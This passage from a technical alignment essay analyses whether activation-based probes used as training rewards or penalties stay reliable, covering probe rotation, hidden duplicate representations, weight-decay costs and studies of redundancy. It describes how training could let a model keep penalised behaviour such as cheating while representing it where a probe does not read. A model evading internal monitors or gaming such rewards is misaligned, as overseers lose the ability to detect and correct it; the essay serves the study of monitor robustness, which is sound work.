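The measured rotation also depends on how the direction is found. An average over matched pairs is fairly stable, but a fitted classifier's weights may rotate a long way when the activations change slightly, because many directions separate its examples about equally well. This can't account for the whole gap with Countdown, because the direction between average activations rotated by about 50° in the harmfulness run with a frozen reference model, although that run trained on harmfulness itself.

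In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) fitted a sparse autoencoder to activations from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from versions of it saved during GRPO training on mathematics. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes activations as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They kept its features fixed and tracked each one's average activity across 13 versions. The largest change was 0.013 at layer 6 and 0.060 at layer 27. About ten features accounted for most of the change, and the ones that grew mainly concerned formatting, such as breaks between steps. About 86% of the growth came in the first 50 training steps.

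This training didn't reward an internal score either. The method's features are fixed, so it can show a direction rotating only as activity that moves from one feature to another.

Both measurements could miss the drift that matters most for a reward. Suppose tone leaks into a truth feature, and confident and hesitant statements are equally common. The feature's average activation stays the same while its correlation with truth falls. Matched sentence pairs also miss the leak, because both sentences in a pair have the same tone and its effect cancels out. In the two-number model, the copy's correlation with truth could fall to 0.32 without changing the direction from matched pairs. That direction would turn only if the copy responded less strongly to truth. If the response vanished, the cosine would be 0.71, so a cosine of 0.99 does rule out a large loss of response.

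| Work | Reward from activations? | Measure | Change after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, attached | Yes | Original probe's balanced accuracy; cosine of refitted probe | 0.98 to 0.57; 0.53 |
| Fel and colleagues, detached or separate frozen model | Yes | Same | 0.98 to 0.87–0.90; 0.65–0.75 |
| Wong and colleagues, detached | Yes | Probe score on the same text, from 0 to 1 | −0.24 on average |
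| Wu and Tang | No | Cosine of average difference between matched sentences | At least 0.99 |
| Du and colleagues | No | Average activation of fixed features | At most 0.060 at layer 27 |

### A rotated direction or a separate copy

A probe's direction can change while the concept's representation stays the same, so the Countdown cosines are not direct evidence that the representation rotated. If a network holds two accurate versions of a variable, two probes can each read a different version, predict the variable perfectly, and be at right angles to each other. The accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98 after refitting doesn't settle what happened in the attached runs, since a fresh probe would work whether training rotated one representation or pushed a copy away from an intact original.

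It would help to know whether the probe from update 150 also worked on the untrained network. If it failed there, training must have created the encoding it reads. If it worked, the information was available along that direction from the start, which would make an existing copy more plausible but would not prove it.

The layer measurements by Wong and colleagues come closer to suggesting a copy. The score fell at layer 22 but not at layers 27 and 35, so the later probes must have used something the drift did not affect. This could be a second version of the concept, either carried past layer 22 in a part of the residual stream that the monitored probe hardly reads, or recomputed by a later layer.

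The team fitted each probe separately on broad examples of deception, so the probes may have picked up different features that occur together in those examples, rather than copies of one concept. A steady average score also doesn't show that the later probes still distinguished cheating from honest code. And if the version at layer 22 was a copy with no influence on the output, the detached penalty should not have pushed it in any particular direction. Either the network made some use of it, or it drifted because training changed weights that it shared with something else.

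## Whether training builds a second copy or removes it

A copy that drifts under a truth reward must have been created either by pretraining or by training on the reward. A second representation needs extra weights, and most training procedures penalise large weights, so one can calculate when the penalty would be small enough for a separate representation for the reward to appear.

### The weight cost of a second representation

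In its simplest form, weight decay adds a penalty to the training loss in proportion to the sum of all the squared weights. Take a two-layer linear network whose input is the concept s. A first-layer weight *a* writes s into a hidden unit, and two second-layer weights, b1 and b2, carry it on to two readers, one that makes predictions and one that produces the reward. If both readers should receive exactly s, then a·b1 and a·b2 must both equal 1, and the sum of squared weights is

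a² + b1² + b2² = a² + 2/a²

This is smallest when a² = √2, where it equals 2√2, or about 2.83. If each reader has its own hidden unit, each unit contributes a² + 1/a², which is at least 2, so the total is at least 4. Sharing gives a smaller total because both readers use the same first-layer weight.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derive a penalty that gives the same two numbers. They study a network in which every input feature has its own hidden unit and two outputs learn different tasks. When the weights are as small as the tasks allow, a feature that the outputs use with strengths β1 and β2 adds 2√(β1² + β2²) to the sum of squared weights. One feature that both outputs use at strength 1 adds 2.83, while two features, each used by a different output at strength 1, add a total of 4.

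The reward may also end up reading a slightly different signal. Suppose that prediction's target is truth, while the reward's target is truth mixed with some confident tone. If truth and tone are perpendicular input directions of equal size, the targets are two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them. Dai, Karzand and Srebro (2021), in *Representation Costs of Linear Neural Networks*, prove that a fully connected linear network with d layers, if its hidden layers are wide enough, can compute a given matrix with a sum of squared weights of

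d · (σ1^(2/d) + σ2^(2/d) + …)

and no less. The σ's are the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it passes on signals along each of its independent directions. For the two readers they are √(1 + cos θ) and √(1 − cos θ), so with two layers the minimum is

2(√(1 + cos θ) + √(1 − cos θ))

The network needs a total squared weight of 2.83 at 0°, 3.86 at 60° and 4 at 90°. For small angles, the increase over 0° is about √2 · θ, with θ in radians. If tone has leaked into the copy at a tenth of the strength of truth, the angle is about 6° and the network needs about 5% more squared weight.

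The extra weight-decay penalty starts out proportional to the angle, so the signal splits only if the benefit of turning exceeds a threshold. Suppose weight decay multiplies the sum of squared weights by α, and each radian that the reward's target turns away from truth lowers the rest of the loss by g. If g is less than √2 · α, even a tiny turn adds more penalty than it saves, so both readers keep the same signal. If g is larger, the signals separate all the way to 90°, because each further degree adds less penalty than the one before. When g is between about 0.75α and 1.41α, a complete split would lower the total loss, but gradient descent that starts from a shared signal won't reach it because the first small step raises the loss.

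So only strong pressure can split the representation. Developers usually set α low, and a reward they add on purpose may well exceed the threshold.

### Depth, nonlinearity and directions already in use

More layers make sharing cheaper relative to duplication. They also make it more expensive for the two targets to differ at all:

| Layers | One shared signal | Two fully separate chains | Extra cost if the targets differ by 1° |
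|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.83 | 4 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 3.78 | 6 | 4.2% |
| 4 | 4.76 | 8 | 9.3% |
| 10 | 10.7 | 20 | 39% |

*Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) notes that as the number of layers grows, the representation cost per layer approaches the rank of the matrix. The rank is the number of independent directions that carry any signal, so a very faint extra direction adds almost as much to this cost as a strong one.

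Ongie and Parhi also prove a lower bound for networks with ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. For the two readers, the bound gives a two-layer ReLU network the same minimum as the linear one at 0° and 90°, and a minimum between 3.72 and 3.86 at 60°. This assumes that the inputs are bounded and that weight decay doesn't apply to the constant terms, so that a ReLU network can imitate a linear one. So the calculation doesn't depend on the network being linear, at least in this small case.

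*Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for shallow networks with many outputs, where weight decay encourages the outputs to share neurons. Shared neurons are weak evidence of a shared concept, though, because the theory in *The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (2024) doesn't require the tasks to be similar. Prediction and reward could share many neurons and still use different variables.

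The residual stream weakens the argument, because signals in a transformer can skip layers. Dai and colleagues show that, in a linear network with shortcuts like these, a very small signal incurs about the same penalty as it would along the shortest path, and a very large one about the same as along the longest. If the shortest path contains only one weight matrix, the formula gives 2 at every angle, so a separate target incurs no more penalty than a shared one. A faint copy could then appear with almost no added penalty, although the added penalty would rise as the copy grew.

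A copy that branches off late also adds little to the weight penalty. If the two readers need identical signals and share the first k of d layers, the minimum sum of squared weights is d · 2^((d − k)/d). In a ten-layer network, this is 10.7 if the paths separate at the last layer, 11.5 if they separate one layer earlier, and 20 if they are separate from the start. Weight decay therefore does little to prevent a duplicate from forming just before the layer the probe reads.

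A more serious problem for a truth reward is that the angle calculation assumes tone enters the network only because the reward reads it, but a language model needs tone to predict text. If prediction already uses truth and tone equally, the minimum weight penalty for the two-layer network with the extra reader is 2(√2 + 1), or 4.83, whatever mixture of the two the reward reads. The reward's target can therefore turn all the way from truth to tone without increasing the penalty. The threshold protects the readout only from directions that the network would have to add.

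All of these figures include the weights that connect the reward's reader to the network, but a real probe is fixed and sits outside the network, so weight decay doesn't apply to it. With a probe weight of c, a separate unit for the reward adds 1/c² to the weight-decay penalty of 2 for prediction alone. The total is 3 when c = 1 and about 2.1 when c = 3, which is another reason to avoid probes with large weights.

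### What happens to a duplicate that already exists

Weight decay might remove copies as well as prevent them. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) describe how this could happen with circuits, the internal mechanisms that turn inputs into outputs. They use it to explain grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training data suddenly starts to generalise after much more training. In their account, the network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising one, and weight decay gradually makes the network rely more on whichever needs smaller weights to produce the same output.

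The paper's theorem concerns circuits that give identical outputs on the training data and whose outputs add together. Let κ be the power by which a circuit's output grows when all its weights grow, which is roughly its number of layers. If κ is at least 2, the optimal solution gives no weight to any circuit less efficient than the best one. If κ is below 2, every circuit keeps some weight. In the paper's simulation, κ is 1.2 and one circuit needs twice the parameter norm of the other, so by the theorem the less efficient circuit should keep an eighth of the other's weight. If κ is 2 and two circuits are equally efficient, weight decay does not affect whether the network keeps one or both.

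Trained networks sometimes keep both a memorising circuit and a generalising one. Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a third), using amounts of data for which the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least 6 of 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, as expected from a mixture of the two. The researchers acknowledge that their explanation of grokking is incomplete, since grokking also happens without weight decay, and that it ignores other constraints, such as interference between circuits.

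*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied the same arithmetic. The networks began with many circular representations of the numbers, and competition left only a few by the end of training, mostly ones that had started with strong signals and gradients. The remaining circles have different frequencies and may contribute different things to the answer, so they aren't necessarily duplicates.

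Training noise can also remove directions. Stochastic gradient descent is noisy because it estimates each step from a random batch of data. *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs* (2023) proves that, in linear networks with weight decay and at least two hidden layers, stochastic gradient descent can jump from a higher-rank solution to a lower-rank one but never back. The proof applies to a fixed objective. A new reward changes the objective, so the solution that used to be best may no longer be.

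In these results the duplicates feed the same output or compete under one fixed objective. A copy used only by the reward doesn't contribute to prediction, so weight decay slowly shrinks it unless an attached score pushes it the other way. AdamW, a common training algorithm, multiplies each weight at every step by 1 minus the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a coefficient of 0.1, an otherwise idle weight loses about 0.04% of its size in 400 steps, the length of the runs by Wong and colleagues. At a learning rate of 0.0003, 300,000 steps of pretraining would shrink it to about a ten-thousandth of its original size. Weight decay could therefore remove an idle copy during a long pretraining run, but it would barely shrink one during a typical round of reward training.

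Reward training also starts from a network that already has features, and reusing one takes less change than making a new one. Lippl and Lindsey calculate this for a network that learns one task, has its output weights reset to a small value γ, and then learns another. With γ = 0.1, their penalty for using a feature at strength 1 is about 0.9 if the earlier task used it equally strongly, and about 8.6 if it didn't use it at all. The lower penalty favours reading the reward from an existing representation, and it applies equally to representations of truth and of tone.

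*Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues, 2022) examines when a network reuses a trained unit and when it uses a spare one. A network with two hidden units learned two targets in turn, each of which needed only one unit. After the first target, one unit had specialised and the other was almost inactive. When the second target was identical to the first, the specialised unit moved briefly and then returned, while the spare stayed mostly inactive. When the targets were perpendicular, the network used the spare unit and the specialised one barely moved. At intermediate angles both units changed, and the network forgot the most about the first target.

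For a truth reward, this suggests that a moderate conflict between truth and what is rewarded would disturb the original representation and raise the prediction loss, which would serve as a warning. A large conflict could create a separate unit without raising that loss. However, Lee and colleagues stopped training on the first target when they began training on the second. If reward training includes a prediction loss, that loss would help restore the original representation and might leave a separate unit even at intermediate angles.

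### Concept flags in Phi-3-Mini

*Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations* (Ye and Cui, 2026) describes the closest test in a language model. Ye and Cui deliberately gave Phi-3-Mini a second representation of several concepts. The model has 3.8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 3,072 dimensions in its residual stream. They reserved 16 of these dimensions as flags for dogs, cats, animals, food and programming, with one to four neighbouring dimensions per concept. A flag was meant to be high when the text the model was writing required knowledge of the concept, and near zero otherwise. They left the other 3,056 dimensions unconstrained.

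Training had two stages. First, the researchers wrote the correct values into the flags at every layer, which let the model learn to use them before it could compute them. They then stopped supplying the values and added a loss, with gradually increasing weight, on the squared difference between the model's flags and the correct ones. They trained all of the model's parameters on about 100 million tokens of synthetic text. The labels depended on the knowledge a text required rather than its wording, so a prompt about the world's most popular pet counted as "dogs" even if it didn't contain the word.

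Ye and Cui describe the default expectation as a failure in which the model writes the flags to reduce the added loss, keeps its own representations in the other dimensions, and never uses the flags when generating text. The flags would then have been an accurate but unused duplicate, and a reward read from them could have drifted.

From layer 5 onwards, the model wrote the flags reliably. To test whether it also used them, the researchers overwrote them at every layer during generation. When they forced on the flags for dogs, animals and programming and asked for a funny story, the model wrote about a dog learning to code. With animals on and dogs off, it wrote about an owl and a squirrel. When they asked for its favourite animal with food on and animals off, it talked about cooking.

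They then tested whether the older representations were still present by fitting linear probes at layer 10 of both the original and the trained model. The probes used all 3,072 dimensions in the original model, but only the 3,056 outside the flags in the trained one. Finance, which had no flag, served as a control.

| Concept, by size of drop | Drop in points | Accuracy outside the flags after training | Accuracy in the original model |
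|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 18.1 | 59.7% | 77.8% |
| Dogs | 10.3 | 59.9% | 70.2% |
| Animals | 9.8 | 72.2% | 82.0% |
| Food | 9.4 | 74.6% | 84.0% |
| Programming | 4.3 | 93.2% | 97.5% |
| Average of the five | 10.4 | 71.9% | 82.3% |
| Finance (control) | 1.6 | 85.4% | 87.0% |

Ye and Cui conclude that once a reliable encoding is available at a fixed place in a network, a second one is redundant, so training gradually removes it. If that also holds for rewards, a second copy might disappear without intervention.

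The steering result is good evidence that the model used the flags, and the control makes a general decline in readability less likely. But much of the older information remained. If each concept were present in half of the test texts, so that guessing was right 50% of the time, the probes would have lost about a third of their advantage over guessing, and only about 9% for programming. A reward probe could still read programming from outside the flags with 93% accuracy.

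Steering also doesn't show that the model had stopped using what remains outside the flags. Overwriting the flags at all 32 layers may overpower another representation that still affects the output. A more direct test would erase what remains outside the flags, leave the flags intact, and measure how much the predictions worsen. The paper also illustrates the steering with individual completions and doesn't give a success rate.

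The training procedure matters even more. The researchers supplied correct flags in the first stage, which made the model depend on them before it had to produce them. They report no run without this stage. Reward training has no equivalent, because nobody writes the correct truth value into the direction that the probe reads. In the second stage, the loss kept the flags accurate by comparing them with labels. An attached reward has no such labels and pushes the score up whether or not the statement is true.

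A drifting copy is therefore much less useful to the model, because the flags were worth using only while they were right. Once a copy starts to respond to tone instead of truth, it predicts the next token less well than the original does, so any pressure towards a single representation should favour the original. That pressure might eventually remove the copy, but it would not repair it. Until then, a reward attached to the copy would keep pushing it in the wrong direction.

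The experiment includes the harmful case. A probe for cats fitted before training would have read the older encoding, which became less informative as the flags took over, even though the model could still write about cats. Removing a redundant representation protects a reward only if the reward is read from the representation that remains.

The efficiency explanation is plausible but not established. Ye and Cui argue that a dimension holding a redundant encoding can't be used for anything else. As evidence, they report that perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.04 in the original model to 11.16 with 16 reserved dimensions, 12.04 with 64 and 12.22 with 128. But the models with reserved dimensions were also trained on synthetic text, and the original wasn't, so these figures combine the loss of dimensions with any other effect of that training. They also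 don't show that the model used the freed dimensions for something else. The older encodings might have faded just because training for prediction no longer maintained them and other learning overwrote them.

### When training blocks a concept that the data require

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on using interpretability to control what models learn, gives reason to expect that training will add representations of a concept rather than remove them. It discusses removing the part of each training update that lies along a concept's direction, and argues that this eventually fails if the data require the concept, because "the model will find a new way to express that concept".

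The essay's example is a model trained on mathematics written in the style of a pirate. Goodfire decomposes the update into directions associated with mathematics, pirate speech and other features. According to the essay, removing the pirate directions doesn't stop the model from learning to talk like a pirate, because the model "routes around the projection". The essay gives no measurements for this claim.

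This claim doesn't necessarily apply to penalised concepts in general, because a projection and a penalty work differently. A projection blocks change along one chosen direction and doesn't penalise the concept elsewhere. A penalty through a probe discourages a high score, and training can also lower the score by changing the behaviour. According to the essay, straightforward training against a probe tends to make the probe less effective, but this could happen through rotation as well as through a new copy.

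The claim is credible under Goodfire's condition. It agrees with the linear analysis by Fel and colleagues, in which blocking a useful concept made a new encoding grow. In the pirate example, every training text still rewards pirate speech, so the pressure to learn it lasts until the model has learned it another way.

Ye and Cui's result is compatible with this because their training created the opposite incentive. It supplied the concept at a fixed place, which made other encodings less useful. Other encodings become more useful under Goodfire's projection because it withholds the concept at one place. A truth reward neither withholds anything from prediction nor supplies a reliable new signal that could replace the old one. If an attached reward builds a copy, it does so because a separate direction raises the score more easily than moving the original would.

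A penalty on cheating is closer to Goodfire's case if cheating is the only way to do well, because the model then gains from keeping the behaviour and representing it where the probe doesn't read. In Countdown, the model could also earn full reward honestly, so once it stopped cheating it had little to gain from a disguised representation.

Goodfire also reports that its hallucination probe kept working through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning when it read the reward from a frozen reference model. The probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model, which the essay calls surprising. The essay gives no accuracy figure for this, but the Countdown runs with a separate frozen model provide similar evidence.

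## How often trained networks hold one concept in several places

If pretraining has already left a copy of a concept in the network, training on a truth reward does not have to create one. Researchers often describe language models as redundant, but they use the word for at least four different arrangements, so the description alone does not show that copies are common. Not all of these arrangements would let a reward drift unnoticed.

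### Four things called redundancy

A reward read from inside a model is most at risk when two directions at the same layer represent the same variable, as h1 and h2 do in the two-number model. If different weights determine their values, one can drift without the other.

A variable can also be readable at several layers. This is normal in a transformer, because whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer cancels it. If truth probes work at layers 10 and 20, they may be reading the same vector twice, in which case a change at layer 10 would carry through to layer 20. The two readings can diverge only if a later layer recomputes the variable from other information. A reward read at layer 10 could then drift while prediction relied on the later version.

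Many units (single elements of a layer's hidden vector, also called neurons) may write along the same direction. The residual stream holds only the sum of what they write, so a probe and a later layer that read along this direction get the same number, and if training changes one unit, both readings change equally. Having many such units makes each one dispensable, as can also happen with attention heads, but the reward is still read from the same variable that the later layer uses.

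Sparse autoencoders add a complication, because they may assign several features to a single direction. Researchers fit the autoencoder after the model has finished training, and another autoencoder might divide the same activations differently. These duplicate features exist only in the autoencoder's description of the model, so the model has no extra copy of the concept that could drift.

### Removing a direction and fitting again

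The standard way to look for several directions at one layer is iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. One fits a linear probe for the concept and scales its weights to a vector w of length 1. One then subtracts the part of every activation that lies along w,

h′ = h − (w · h)w

and fits a new probe on what remains. If the new probe still works, one removes its direction too, and continues until no new probe beats a chosen threshold. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), which used the method on reasoning models' hidden representations, the threshold was an accuracy of 0.1 and the procedure took at most three rounds.

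The number of rounds can be higher or lower than the number of copies. Suppose h1 and h2 both equal s. A typical probe weights them equally, so it points along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the difference between h1 and h2, which is zero. Both representations disappear in one round, although training could still change one without the other.

The test can also find two directions when there is only one representation. Let

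h1 = s + e1

h2 = e2

where s is +1 or −1 and the errors e1 and e2 follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Only h1 carries truth. But h2 helps to cancel the error in h1, so the best probe is proportional to h1 − 0.8·h2, and it reaches an AUC of 0.99. Removing this direction leaves 0.8·h1 + h2, which still contains some of s and gives an AUC of 0.75. A researcher who saw these two numbers might suspect a weaker second copy that isn't there.

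The method also counts only linear encodings. Fel and colleagues showed in image experiments that a concept can survive in a form that only a nonlinear probe can detect.

### The sound of a word and the language of a text

English uses "an" before vowel sounds and "a" before consonant sounds, whatever the spelling, as in "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, looked for whether a word starts with a vowel sound in the token embeddings (the fixed vectors a model looks up before its first layer) of three language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, they fitted a probe on 9,000 to 10,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agreed, then tested it on words where the two conflict, such as "hour". The probes classified 129 of the 132 exceptions correctly.

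After Kim and Lee removed the probe's direction, a new linear probe did no better than chance in cross-validation, and a small neural network also stayed near chance. They then gave the models made-up tokens that differed only along that direction, and the models' preference for "a" or "an" changed accordingly. The models therefore use this direction, and neither kind of probe found the feature anywhere else in the embeddings.

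This is good evidence for a concept with a single direction, but it applies only to the embeddings. When a model outputs "a" or "an", the next word isn't in the text yet. Kim and Lee found that the model predicts that word internally and bases the article on its sound. The feature therefore appears again deeper in the network, at a different token position. The test also could not have detected a second direction that always agreed with the first.

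Language identity gives the opposite result. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found an axis that separated English from Chinese activations at each layer of Qwen 3.5-2B. Shifting activations along this axis at layer 18 made the model answer English prompts almost entirely in Chinese, while an equally large shift in a random direction had almost no effect. But when the axis was removed at any one early or middle layer, the share of Chinese characters in answers to Chinese prompts stayed at 89%. Only removal at the last layer, 24, had a large effect, reducing the share to 18%.

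Srivastav concludes that the encoding of language is "partially redundant", but the experiment doesn't show which kind of redundancy is involved. Srivastav removed the axis at only one layer at a time, so later layers might have recomputed the language. Other directions at the same layer might also have encoded it. The axis was the one principal component, out of 150, that best separated the two languages, so removing it left any difference along the other 149 in place. Even a single language direction would survive the removal if it were spread over several components.

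In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) removed more than one direction, using school mathematics problems in eleven languages and four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They removed a subspace that captured the differences between languages, then fitted new probes to identify the language. The new probes were over 99.7% accurate at every layer and subspace size tested. In contrast, removing ten directions at a middle layer reduced the accuracy of a probe fitted before the removal to between 24% and 36% in three of the models, though it stayed at 95% in the fourth.

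Identifying one of eleven languages is harder than answering a yes-or-no question, and the average activations for the eleven languages can span ten dimensions even if nothing is duplicated. Languages differ in their alphabets, common words and word order, and any of these could be enough to identify the language. The surviving information is therefore probably a set of related variables rather than copies of a single one.

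Punglia and colleagues caution that their probes do not show whether the model uses the information that survives. Their generation results with Qwen2.5-7B suggest that it uses some directions beyond the main one. Without an edit, 99.8% of answers were in the requested language. An edit along a single language direction lowered this to 99.3%, and a ten-direction edit at half the strength lowered it to 80.6%.

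### Single units, whole directions and dictionary features

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) gives a clear example of many units writing the same direction. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter language model in which some units compute explicit logical combinations, such as "A but not B". One first-layer unit seemed to distinguish function words like "the" from content words. Ablating it changed the prediction loss by less than 0.001 nats (the unit of loss under the natural logarithm), so it looked irrelevant.

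Oskin then removed the whole direction associated with this distinction from the layer's output. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of the same size. For a direction that marks sentence boundaries, the figure was 228 times. The model depended on both directions, but many units contributed to each one. Someone who tested capability entanglement by ablating single units could therefore conclude that prediction doesn't need a concept it depends on heavily.

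The same model also showed signs of redundancy across layers. Removing the logical units from any one of the deeper layers raised the loss only a little. Removing them from every layer at once raised it by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to only about 3.5 nats. The layers could be partly compensating for one another, but the gap could also arise because damage in one layer disrupts the next. Removing an equal number of ordinary units from every layer raised the loss by almost as much, 4.63 nats. These results come from one small model with an unusual design, so they are weak evidence of how common either pattern is.

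Sparse autoencoders can also contain features that look like copies of each other. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder gives the direction it adds to the reconstructed activations. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) examined more than 600 autoencoders and describe a pattern they call feature sharding, in which two features have nearly the same decoder direction but are active in different contexts. Training favours sparse features, so an autoencoder can replace one broad feature with several narrow ones without activating more features on any given text.

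In an autoencoder for the small model Pythia-160M, for example, one feature was active around "the" and another around possessives such as "their" and "whose". The first was active 316 times in the test and the second 57 times, but they were active together only 7 times. When Zhang and Wang added each feature's direction to the model's activations in the same prompts, the output changed in very similar ways (cosine similarity 0.94). In the wider analysis, 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions were mostly active at different positions.

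Features that accounted for the most activity also had the most near-duplicates, 1.64 times the average in the median autoencoder. Counting features would therefore tend to overstate the number of copies most for heavily used concepts. However, the main analysis used a loose threshold, counting any pair with a decoder cosine above 0.7 as redundant. That allows an angle of up to 46°, and the two determiner features were about 42° apart. Some of these pairs may reflect real differences inside the model.

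Sharding is still a problem if the reward comes from a single autoencoder feature. A feature that is active only for true statements in formal prose would give no reward for the same statements in casual prose. Training could then raise the reward by making the writing more formal, without changing the model's representation of truth.

### Truth, refusal and their close relatives

Studies of truth directions have mixed results. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) took pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and found the main direction along which the activations of each pair differ. For 45 pairs of well-known facts, this direction gave an AUC of 0.938 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 0.989 for a full linear probe. Combining every layer improved on the best single layer by at most 0.02, and Vicidomini concludes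 that truth is one-dimensional for facts the model knows.

The full probe's advantage is consistent with this. In the example with correlated errors, h1 alone gives an AUC of 0.92 and the best probe gives 0.99, although only h1 carries truth. The gap was larger on a harder mixture of two datasets with many facts the model probably didn't know, where the single direction scored 0.638 and the probe 0.841. Vicidomini attributes this partly to weaker knowledge and partly to different kinds of facts possibly having somewhat different truth directions.

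Two directions in a model can look like copies of each other until they are tested on negated sentences. A direction fitted on affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on new affirmative sentences but only 0.079 on negated ones, where it almost always scored false sentences above true ones. A natural reading is that the model represents both the truth of the whole sentence and the truth of the claim without the "not". For example, "Sydney is not the capital of Australia" is true, but the claim that Sydney is the capital is false. On affirmative sentences the two are the same, so a direction for either one would predict truth equally well.

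A recoverable second direction may therefore represent a correlate, a different variable that agrees with the concept on the test data. A probe may read the correlate by mistake, and the reward would then be wrong wherever the two variables disagree, even without drift. But a correlate isn't necessarily free to drift, because the model may need it for prediction, as it presumably needs the truth of the unnegated claim.

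The same caution applies to other reports of several truth directions. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted one direction for "is true" and another for "is false" and found that they were not opposites. Their effective rank, which would be 1 if they lay on the same line and 2 if they were perpendicular, was 1.73 or 1.93 depending on the fitting method. But a model may be unsure whether a statement is true or false, so the two directions can represent different variables. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), early layers seem to carry surface features that a probe can detect instead of truth, and truth directions become unreliable when judging a statement requires intermediate calculations.

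*From Directions to Cones* (2025) has stronger evidence for several directions because it changed the model's activations and observed the outputs. It found other directions, at right angles to the main one, that also steered the model's judgements of truth. The paper describes such directions as possibly "semantically adjacent", which leaves open what they represent. For instance, a direction for a general tendency to agree could make a model call more statements true without representing which statements are true.

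Srivastav contrasts language with refusal, which Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 to depend on a single direction. But Fel and colleagues point out that models encode whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. A probe trained on refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones could read either variable, and the difference would appear only when the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

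Such overlap can be common in arithmetic. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) fitted probes for many quantities involved in addition and multiplication, using subspaces with a median of nine dimensions. The subspaces of two concepts aligned more closely than chance in 80% of the comparisons for addition and 90% for multiplication. The paper attributes this partly to related quantities depending on the same digits. A nine-dimensional subspace doesn't necessarily contain nine copies of a concept, because the average activations for a digit's ten possible values can span nine dimensions.

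None of these studies shows two directions that carry exactly the same truth variable, with prediction using only one of them. They don't rule it out either, because most of their tests would count two directions that always agree as one. It is unknown how often trained networks contain such exact copies. In the concept-flag experiment, older encodings faded once a reliable one was available, which is some reason to expect pretraining to remove duplicates.

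### How a fitted probe divides its weight

If a copy exists, an ordinary probe will probably read it. With two identical representations, h1 = h2 = s, a probe c1·h1 + c2·h2 reads s exactly whenever its weights add up to 1, as in the two-number model. But most fitting procedures also penalise the sum of the squared weights, c1² + c2². Using h1 alone gives a penalty of 1, while splitting the weight evenly gives the minimum, 0.5. With k identical representations, the probe puts 1/k of its weight on each, and the penalty falls to 1/k. In the two-number model, an even split between h1 and h2 let the readout rise by 25 instead of 0.1.

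A copy doesn't need to be as strong as the original to cause trouble. Suppose h2 = *a*·s, where *a* is the copy's relative strength. The weights that read s exactly with the smallest squared penalty are

c1 = 1/(1 + *a*²)

c2 = *a*/(1 + *a*²)

For *a* = 0.1, these weights are about 0.99 and 0.1, and the copy contributes only 1% of the initial reading. But the push on the copy depends on its weight rather than its share of the reading. A copy this faint would be easy to miss, yet if prediction doesn't use it, the readout rises about as far as it did in the two-number model with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

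A probe that takes the difference between the average activations on true and false statements has the same problem. In this example, it points along (1, *a*), as the penalised probe does. Fel and colleagues used a difference of averages for their harmfulness reward, though they read the reward from a frozen reference model.

Noise is another reason to use both representations. If h1 and h2 have independent errors of equal size, averaging them halves the error variance, so even an unpenalised probe would weight them equally. If the error variance of h2 is four times that of h1, the most accurate weights are 0.8 for h1 and 0.2 for h2. The probe gives the copy zero weight only in special cases, such as when the copy has all of the original's errors plus some of its own.

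Penalising the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares would change how the weight is divided between representations. If two representations are equally strong, every split between them gives the same penalty of 1. If one is stronger and neither is noisy, all the weight goes to the stronger one. That would exclude a faint copy, but the strongest representation may not be the right one to reward. When Vicidomini mixed affirmative and negated sentences, the main direction of difference between true and false sentences had a cosine of 0.96 with the direction that reverses under negation, and only 0.16 with the direction that tracks truth in both kinds of sentence.

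## Backup heads and the hydra effect

When researchers ablate one component of a network, later components may change in ways that offset part of the damage, which interpretability researchers call self-repair. The network's predictions can therefore stay nearly the same even if they had depended on the ablated component. This is another reason, besides many units writing along the same direction, not to test capability entanglement by ablation alone.

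### Direct effect and total effect

Each layer of a transformer has two parts. The MLP layer is a small feed-forward network that works on one token position at a time, and the attention layer moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several attention heads. Each head computes how much weight to give every earlier position, then writes information from the heavily weighted positions into the residual stream at the current position. A head could, for example, carry a name from the start of a sentence to its end.

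After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, which it then turns into a probability. Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. The residual stream is the sum of what all the components wrote, so a logit is also a sum, with one contribution from each component. (A normalisation step rescales the stream just before the end, so the sum is exact only if one holds that scale fixed.)

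Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Australia is", and these invented numbers are the contributions to the logit of "Canberra":

| Component | Normal contribution | After ablating head A |
|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3 | 0 |
| Head B, in a later layer | 0.5 | 2 |
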